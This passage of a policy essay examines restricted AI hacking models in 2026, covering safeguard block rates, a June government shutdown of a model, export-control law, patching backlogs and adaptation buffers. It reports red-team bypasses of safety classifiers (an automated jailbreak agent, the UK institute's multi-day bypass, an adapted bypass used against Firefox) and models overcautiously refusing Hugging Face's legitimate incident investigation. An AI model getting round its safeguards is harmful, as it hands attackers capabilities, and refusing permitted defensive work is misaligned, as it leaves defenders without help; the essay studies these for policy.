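The only user count for OpenAI's programmes is a rough one from *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, an outside summary of an OpenAI post. It describes the programme before Daybreak as growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If that is accurate, OpenAI admitted far more people than Anthropic did, though to weaker models.

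The block rates in the table do not show whose safeguards are better, because they measure different things. The 91.5 percent, from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), is how often the model itself refused when testers tried to get around its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of the same requests. OpenAI's classifiers add another layer of protection, which the 91.5 percent does not include. Anthropic's 407 of 410 is the result for its whole screening system, on a test in which nobody tried to hide anything.

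### Errors and leaks

A classifier that misses fewer attacks usually blocks more legitimate work. By August, many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security and would at first cause more friction than the company wanted.

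The opposite error, failing to block a harmful request, is harder to measure because testers can count only the bypasses they find. Anthropic built an AI agent that tried to get other models to carry out short attack tasks. The agent had up to 400 turns and could start again after being blocked. It completed 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. Some of the tasks were simple, so the 5 percent figure somewhat overstates the danger.

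In a public competition, human testers made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work and found two bypasses, each of which worked for a single task. They did not find a universal jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks most kinds of forbidden request. However, they attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5 itself, and they could not automate their attempts through a direct connection to the model.

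Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's final safeguards and got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a bypass that got answers to single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Another team, Trajectory Labs, took five days to adapt a bypass to the launch safeguards and used it to exploit a flaw in Firefox, again on Opus 4.8.

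Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand the best experts for several days, and it relies on monitoring to catch anyone who gets through. Several days of expert work is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a minor one for an intelligence service. Even so, a bypass of a hosted model may not last, because the developer can retrain the classifier and close the user's account. Neither measure affects someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

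People can also gain access to a restricted model without defeating a classifier. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that members of a Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview between April and June, partly through a contractor's access. According to the post, restricting a model mostly stops people who ask for permission. The post doesn't indicate that the group attacked anyone, but Anthropic had meant to limit the model to a short list of organisations.

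Each new member makes such a leak more likely. If each of *n* organisations has a chance *q* of letting somebody in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each organisation has a 1 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 percent with 50 organisations and about 78 percent with 150. The 1 percent figure is invented, and careful organisations will be less likely to have a leak than careless ones. Still, a developer who gives more defenders access should expect intruders and needs to be able to detect them.

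A developer can revoke a leaked login but cannot recall stolen weights. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concedes that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, which also contain the model's hacking skill. Anthropic adds that it does not currently believe such states are making this a priority.

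### The June 2026 shutdown

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government tested how quickly a developer could recall a hosted model. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States.

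Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

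The government's reasons are known mostly from press reports. According to *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, Amazon had given the administration a report on a way around the models' safeguards, and the White House worried that China could gain access. RANE describes the bypass as giving access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic describes it as a bypass of Fable 5. Because the two models share their weights, a complete bypass of Fable 5's security safeguards would amount to having Mythos 5. The main disagreement was over whether this bypass came anywhere near that.

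Anthropic said it did not. On June 12 it complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, already known flaws.

In a later account, on June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Amazon's researchers had reached only the safety margin, and the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

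A better argument for the government is that one weakness suggests others. Amazon's researchers were probably not the only people looking, and a national security official might not want to wait for the next report. But this argument would have been just as strong on the day of release, because Anthropic's system card of June 9 already contained the British institute's results, which went beyond what Anthropic says Amazon found. The government had also helped test the safeguards before the launch.

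The models returned in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so without an export order.

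On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's published commitments include earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the decision publicly.

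Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. Anthropic says government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government shut down a model whose safeguards its own researchers considered strong, and defenders now have to work with a stricter filter.

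The recall itself worked, though. Within hours of a single letter, Fable 5 was unavailable to all its users, and nobody outside the company could keep it running. Four days later, while Fable 5 was still off, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. If the Chinese government had ordered Z.ai to withdraw them the following week, the company could have deleted its own download page, but people who already had the weights could have kept using and copying them.

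Even with a hosted model, a recall ends further use but cannot retrieve what the model has already written. Users kept whatever Fable 5 wrote for them in its three days on sale, including any patches, exploits or collections of answers suitable for distillation.

### An export licence for using a model

The June letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally publishes a list of goods, software and technology that need an export licence. With this kind of letter, it can instead tell one company that particular exports need a licence, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. This makes the letter quick to issue, and it is why the order did not bind Anthropic's competitors.

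The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

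Both grounds presuppose that the department has authority over the thing it wants to control. Mayer Brown finds three novelties here:

- The department treated the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights. By law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one.
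- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power.
- It required a licence for every foreign person in the world, although the rule about military intelligence concerns particular countries.

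The law firm thinks the order had some basis. Given what the models could reportedly do, it says, the public record supports the finding that foreign intelligence services posed a risk. The weak point is the step from that risk to requiring a licence worldwide to use a chatbot. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls while the case was pending.

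### The precedent of encryption

Justin Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that export controls on digital goods such as software and data "have historically fared far worse" than controls on physical goods. Customs officers can stop a crate of machine parts, but software crosses borders without passing through customs. A single copy of software can also be duplicated to supply everyone, while a smuggled crate supplies only the parts inside it.

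Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, is the best-known precedent. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so software companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values, few enough for computers of the time to try them all. The 128-bit keys that Americans could buy in the US had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

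Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years but brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages and turned them back into software.

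Meanwhile the government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's control. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the department's export regulations cover dual-use items, which have both military and civilian applications. In 2000, with strong encryption widely available from foreign suppliers, the government dropped most of its restrictions on encryption exports. The department used the same export regulations against Anthropic thirty years after the transfer.

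The export controls on encryption worked better than the story of PGP suggests. They failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who really wanted it, but for most of a decade they kept it out of many ordinary products. This included products sold in the United States, because companies disliked maintaining a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. If the government's goal was only to keep most people on weaker encryption for a few more years, the controls partly succeeded.

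The export rules on encryption hurt defenders. In 2015, long after the rules had gone, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. Restricting security tools can therefore create vulnerabilities that remain after the reason for the restriction has gone.

The government's strongest reply to Sherman is that Fable 5's customers never had a copy of the model. Zimmermann's program spread because people could copy it. Foreign users of Fable 5 received answers from a machine that Anthropic controlled, and they lost access the day the government objected. In this respect, a hosted model is even easier to control than a crate of machine parts, which the government would first have to find.

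That is a good reply about enforcement, but it undermines the legal case. The more the government insists that the model never left Anthropic's computers, the harder it is to explain what Anthropic exported. Congress could solve this by passing the remote access bill, which would give the department a power suited to hosted models.

The reply also doesn't address substitutes. Foreign companies sold strong encryption in the 1990s, and Chinese companies now publish models a few months behind the American ones. With a US company's open-weight model, the government would be in the same position as it was with PGP. It could forbid publication beforehand, but a licence requirement imposed after publication would come too late.

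### Powers of recall in Europe and at the FTC

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first evaluate the model and discuss its concerns with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

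This resembles the "statutory process" that Anthropic asked for on June 12, because the law sets out the grounds and steps before any dispute begins. It is also slower than sending a letter. The Commission could not have used this process against Fable 5 in June, because its power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026.

The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. For a hosted model, the developer can do this in the EU by blocking European customers. For an open-weight model, the Commission could order the developer to stop offering the weights, and it might persuade websites that host copies to remove them. The Commission has no practical way to disable copies on people's own computers, and a developer with no business in Europe may not be deterred by a fine.

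In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models, which goes further than switching them off. Its power comes from a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' pictures. The company had misled users about how it used and kept those pictures. A year later the FTC required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

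The FTC believes a company should not keep the benefit of data it obtained or used improperly. This principle doesn't fit hacking skill well, because models learn it largely from public text, ordinary code and practice tasks. The agency would have a better case against a developer that lied to customers about its safeguards. Even then, removal works so badly that the agency could hardly order the developer to delete only the dangerous part. It would have to order the deletion of the whole model or settle for limits on its use.

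Neither the European Commission nor the FTC appears to have used these powers against a frontier model. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to addressing copies held by others. The agency required the company to delete photos from its face-recognition system, along with any algorithms built on them, and to tell outside firms that had received the material to do the same. Rite Aid knew which firms those were, whereas a developer that has published its weights has no list of the people who downloaded them.

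## What defenders gain from a delay

Restricting a hosted model keeps its hacking skill from most attackers until other developers' models catch up. In 2026, open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to do so. Defenders gain from this delay only if they use it to repair software and users install the repairs.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

Someone first has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, and report it to the software's maker. The maker then writes a patch, and users install it. Current figures for these steps come mainly from Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, and from Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat, quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026).

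| Step | Time or pace |
|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | More than ten times as fast as before, according to several Glasswing partners |
| Confirming it | Outside firms had reviewed 17 percent of Anthropic's open-source findings by November |
| Reporting it | The finder customarily keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch |
| Writing the patch | Two weeks on average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found |
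| Installing the patch | More than 40 days on average for a critical flaw at a Fortune 500 company |

The two-week average probably understates how long patches take. When Anthropic gave that figure, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws the company had reported. The average covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the slow ones. The 40-day figure is Hellekson's estimate for large companies.

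There can also be a gap between the last two steps. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that programmers have fixed in a project's main code but not in the version people use. The parking machine's maker might correct the clock error in next year's model and forget the machines already in car parks. Anyone who reads the corrected code can then learn about a flaw that owners of the older machines cannot patch.

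Hellekson says attackers now exploit flaws, on average, seven days before anyone else knows the flaws exist, and that this was already true before Mythos Preview. Attackers find some flaws first, and these pull the average down. If they exploit one flaw 30 days before its disclosure and another 16 days after, the average is seven days before disclosure. The figure therefore doesn't measure how fast attackers can use a published patch to develop an attack, which is what matters to a company that needs 40 days to install the patch. Measuring that would require counting only the flaws that attackers began to exploit after the patch came out.

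### What Project Glasswing fixed

Soon after the launch in April, Anthropic said that more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans* repeats the figure. It was that high mostly because the flaws had only recently been found. Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software.

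| Open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 1,862 reviewed reports and another 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without that review.

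Patrick Garrity, who has tracked the project since April, counts only 217 fixes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The dashboard's count is the better measure of repairs, though 629 patches in seven months is still few. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of the post.

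The rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, reflects a correction to Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of the company's own. The rise is therefore not a sign, as Garrity takes it to be, that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

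Garrity's earlier work offers better evidence for his point. In June, VulnCheck listed cases in which a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, and described an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. If other defenders can find the same flaws without Mythos Preview, some attackers presumably can too, and restricting the model does not keep those attackers from finding the flaws before they are patched.

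The open-source figures also leave out most of what Glasswing's members did with their own software. In the first month they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but, except for Mozilla, they have not published how many they fixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. That was almost half as many fixes as Anthropic's whole open-source effort had produced by November. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

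Schneier was suspicious of the May results, complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of flaws each member has fixed.

Members might also have repaired many of these flaws without a restricted model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, companies used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. Nobody has measured what Glasswing added, which is the number of flaws that members fixed only because they had Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it.

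### Too few people to check and repair

Anthropic says the business customers were faster because they were fixing their own code. Open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers. Hellekson says some critical projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, and others have none. A company can demand a fix from a software seller, but with an abandoned open-source project "there's no one you can call."

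The first bottleneck comes before maintainers learn of a flaw. Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step" and says nobody has yet had time to report many of the confirmed flaws. Reporting them faster would leave them waiting on the maintainers instead, some of whom have already asked the company to slow down.

In October, Anthropic moved some of the work of checking security findings to open-source maintainers. Its new OSS Scanner sends findings that no person has reviewed to maintainers who request them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with their serious reports, so the projects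 with the fewest people will benefit least.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 Anthropic reports on curl that his project has published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Part of the difference may be that a tester can confirm that a program misbehaves, but the maintainer knows whether anyone could exploit the misbehaviour in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that the reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

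The curl maintainers spent time on these reports even when they were wrong. Since October 26, the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Cornelißen describes the rule but doesn't mention that it lets attackers read about these flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, had a better experience. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially values reports that include a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away. A model that finds flaws but refuses to write exploits would therefore leave maintainers with more of the checking, the work they have least time for.

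The dashboard allows a rough estimate of the backlog. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched 532 more flaws in 164 days, or about 3.2 a day. At that pace, the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported and nobody had patched would take

4,458 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1,390 days

or nearly four years. This overstates the problem somewhat, since many reports were recent and some of the unreviewed ones are surely wrong. But Anthropic also had tens of thousands of findings that it had not yet reported. A few more months of restriction would make little difference to a queue like this unless more people worked through it. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the patches into use.

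### How a delay reduces exposure

Once a patch exists, a delay can be very valuable. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that users fix half of the remaining exposed systems every three months. After *t* months, the share still exposed is

(1/2)^(*t*/3)

A six-month delay leaves a quarter of the systems exposed, and a twelve-month delay leaves a sixteenth. Defenders protect half of all systems in the first three months, but only about 6 percent in months ten through twelve.

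This assumes that the patch is ready on the first day. If it takes three months to find and confirm the flaw and write the patch, users have only three months of a six-month delay left to install it, and half the systems are still exposed at the end. In a four-month delay, they have only one month, and about 79 percent of the systems are still exposed.

Some devices can never be updated. Their maker may have gone out of business, or may never have provided a way to install new software. If *u* is the share of such devices, the exposed share becomes

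*u* + (1 − *u*) × (1/2)^(*t*/3)

| Delay after the patch | Exposed if every system can be updated | Exposed if one in ten never can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 50% | 55% |
| 6 months | 25% | 32.5% |
| 12 months | 6.3% | 15.6% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 10.4% |

In the second case, the share never falls below 10 percent, however long the delay. After two years, almost all the exposed systems are ones that a patch can't help, so waiting longer barely lowers the share. The owners of those systems could still use the time to replace them or disconnect them from the internet. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings, a second login step besides the password, and thorough records of network activity.

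How much the share of exposed systems matters also depends on the attacker. A ransomware gang that will take any victim may do well even if only one system in sixteen is exposed, but a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry has lost the opportunity if that ministry installed the patch.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to indefinitely keep such capabilities from spreading would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. She wrote the essay before Mythos Preview, with hacking and biological weapons in mind.

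Her argument starts from the observation that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A government can therefore watch the most advanced developers by concentrating on a few enormous computing centres. But to stop anyone from having a model that can attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year, because the computers needed keep getting smaller and cheaper.

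To show where this leads, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch only the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is developing this way, although real nuclear weapons have not.

Many supporters of open-weight models conclude from this that governments should not restrict anything. Toner objects that this does nothing to reduce the danger. She wants society to use the buffer to prepare, and she suggests three kinds of work for cybersecurity. Governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect and help them change their practices. They could encourage companies to build the best available models into defensive products before attackers have equivalent models.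 They could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She presents these as sketches because she is not a security specialist. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had similarly called for adaptation alongside changes to what the models can do.

Toner thinks the buffer is worth lengthening and sees two ways to do it. Developers can keep new abilities private for a while and delay open releases, so the buffer ends later. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so preparation starts sooner. Her view therefore supports a restriction like Anthropic's, as long as it is temporary and defenders use the time to prepare.

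In 2026 the buffer lasted less than five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to Z.ai's release of the weights of the roughly comparable GLM-5.3. That is enough time to patch Firefox but not to change how every water company runs its network. Toner accepts that a buffer may prove too short, and that new techniques may suddenly improve the hacking abilities of models that have already spread. Her point about forecasting is the best answer to the short buffer. Models were clearly getting better at security work throughout 2025, so infrastructure operators had reason to start preparing before the announcement.

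### Defenders who go without

Restricting a model also takes a tool away from defenders who are not on the access list. Organisations outside Glasswing had to prepare for its members' patches without the model that had found the flaws.

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best-documented example. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, describes how the company used AI agents to study the intruder's more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company had to give the model large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The commercial models it tried first blocked those requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The Stack notes that Hugging Face did not name those models.

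The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and took hours to finish an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords from leaving its systems. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew a broader conclusion than the incident report did. He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). This is a sensible test, but it supports fewer changes than he seems to want. GLM-5.2 could analyse an attack, so blocking that task in American models protected nobody. But it was far worse than the leading American models at writing browser exploits, so in July his test would have allowed a limit on that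 task. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Supporters of the restrictions can reply that exemptions were available. OpenAI already had its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and in May Anthropic had announced a Cyber Verification Program that lifts some safeguards for security professionals. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack and urged other defenders to apply (OpenAI, 2026). Schneier had guessed in Schneier on Security that Hugging Face's French origins probably excluded it from special access, but OpenAI's decision suggests they did not.

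The reply is only partly convincing. A company in the middle of an attack cannot wait for somebody to approve an application, so an exemption helps only those who applied earlier. Following Hugging Face's own advice also takes planning, since a company has to choose and install an open-weight model in advance. Large security teams can do both. A small business that first thinks about the problem on the day of an attack will probably have neither an exemption nor an installed model, so developers would need a way to approve emergency access within hours.

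The harm to Hugging Face was real but limited, because it found a good enough substitute. Defenders who need the best model to find flaws have no substitute. Anthropic partly solved this problem in August by letting Mythos 5 scan business customers' code and giving them the results without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives defenders most of the benefit with far less risk of misuse, but it would not have helped Hugging Face investigate an intrusion.

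### Attack and defence, now and later

In the short run, the skill probably favours attackers. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it the same day, while a defender has to wait for a patch and then for everyone to install it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, also warned in April that attackers would "gain disproportionate benefit" because companies had not designed their patching for this many flaws (memo quoted in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026). Early access for defenders offsets some of the disadvantage, mainly where one organisation writes the software and can also update it quickly.

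Anthropic expects a dangerous interim and then a world in which hacking is far less common. Hacking should decline because developers will be able to search their code for flaws before they release it. If they fix a flaw at that stage, they avoid the slow steps of reporting it, keeping it secret and getting millions of users to install a patch. Developers also have the source code and can search it before an attacker has seen the program.

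This works only if the search finds nearly everything that a later attacker's model could find. Mozilla's experience with Firefox gives some support to Schneier's concern that newer models will attack what older ones produced. Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6 on the browser when Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81. The lower second count might mean Firefox has fewer flaws left, but the two searches used different models and amounts of effort. Even if new software becomes very secure, devices that cannot be updated will remain vulnerable until somebody replaces them.

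Patches also address only part of the problem. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, cited by IT Brew, found that one in five incidents, excluding errors and misuse, began with an exploited flaw.

Data on real attacks in 2026 are still thin. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited only two of them by November. That is 0.45 percent, whereas attackers have historically exploited 5 to 6 percent of all discovered flaws. Garrity concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful programme would also produce a low rate, because defenders found these flaws first and most had a patch by the time they became public. Many of the flaws were also recent, and attackers may yet use them against systems whose owners are slow to update.

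AI-run attacks have also begun. In July, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack outside a laboratory, according to Forlini, and soon afterwards found a new version that targeted companies' trained AI models. These cases are too few to show whether such attacks are becoming common. It is also too early to learn much from VulnCheck's figures about what attackers will do with models like Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 had been available for only about ten weeks when Garrity published them.

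## Policies that remain when a capability cannot be withdrawn

By December 2026, anyone with the right hardware could run a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, and no law could take back the copies already downloaded. Governments and companies could still strengthen the systems under attack, publish less for future models to learn from, set conditions on the next open-weight release, keep the strongest models and chips from spreading, or slow work on stronger models. To compare these policies, it helps to ask what each one acts on, who has to comply, whether it works if only one country adopts it, and what it does about the copies people already have.

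### Strengthening defence

A patched flaw is useless to an attacker whether they use GLM-5.3 or Mythos 5, so defence works even against models already in circulation. It also doesn't require rivals to agree. A country that pays to patch open-source software protects both its own people and foreigners who run the same code.

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a briefing from the policy research group IAPS. The credits pay for running the model, which mostly helps people find flaws, but the backlog is in checking and repairing them. The donations could pay for people to do that work. At an illustrative $150,000 a year per maintainer, $4 million would employ about 27 for one year. IAPS notes that most launch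 partners were large technology firms, and that outsiders cannot tell how much of the programme reaches open-source maintainers.

Anthropic's free scans and OpenAI's Daybreak have since widened access to strong models. In the spring, though, Glasswing appeared to leave out the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose products run power grids and water plants. IAPS wants the US national laboratories to run a separate programme for them.

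It also proposes public money for open-source software. The National Science Foundation could pay universities to find and patch flaws, and the government could offer rewards modelled on Germany's Sovereign Tech Resilience programme, which pays both the researcher who finds a flaw and the maintainer who fixes it. Paying researchers matters because they can often earn more by selling a serious flaw in free software to a broker, a criminal or a state than by reporting it. Paying maintainers addresses the shortage of people to fix flaws.

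The most serious objection to relying on defence is that the organisations with the most to lose are the slowest to patch. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, cited by IAPS, only 15 percent installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half said they lacked staff or expertise, and about as many feared the downtime.

Attackers are exploiting disclosed flaws faster. IAPS cites a tracker that puts the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018 and 20 hours in April 2026. The real fall is probably smaller. If the tracker groups flaws by disclosure date, attackers have had eight years to exploit those from 2018 but only days or weeks to exploit those from April 2026, so the latest average leaves out flaws that will take longer to exploit. But even if the true average is several weeks, a water company that patches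 every quarter will often patch too late.

Defenders can respond by putting more effort into preventing flaws. Safer programming languages are the best-tested way to do this. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers have long used such mistakes to take control of programs. Rust and similar languages prevent most of them. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent, after its programmers began writing most new code in safer languages while leaving most of the old code unchanged.

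IAPS suggests grants for rewriting open-source software in such languages, and wants the US government to finish a proposed rule requiring its contractors to follow secure development standards. The rule would give software makers a commercial reason to act without waiting for a general law. But a safer language cannot prevent every flaw. The parking machine that gives free tickets when the clocks go back would still do so if rewritten in Rust, because the mistake is in its makers' assumptions about time. New code also does not help a pump controller whose maker went out of business years ago.

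Organisations that cannot keep up with their own security work may outsource it. Just Security expects schools, hospitals and utilities to move to cloud services run by a few companies that get early access to strong models. This would probably make the average hospital safer, but a single flaw at one of those companies could expose thousands of hospitals at once.

### Publishing less

Security researchers argued over what to publish long before language models existed. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins, which did not come. In 2001, after several destructive worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft accused researchers who published exploit code of "information anarchy". Many replied that companies, including Microsoft, had ignored flaws until somebody made them public.

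Both sides in those disputes had human readers in mind. Models now learn from the same write-ups and can do much of a novice's work, so Patrick Fussell of IBM expects the most advanced work to move to invitation-only groups whose members agree to keep it away from crawlers. He expects introductory material to stay public. He already sees speakers describing a technique without releasing the code.

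Fussell thinks techniques would then stay effective for longer and the gap between professionals and casual attackers would widen again. The change would hurt newcomers, who could no longer find the best work by searching for it, and companies that build their detection tools from public research.

Keeping an attack technique private gives limited protection. Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits without deliberate security training, so a model that programs well can probably work out many attacks that nobody has written up. Secrecy does stop a model from simply recalling the technique, and it has some effect even on downloaded models, whose users cannot look up what nobody has posted. But open-source projects publish their patches, and a patch often shows where the flaw was.

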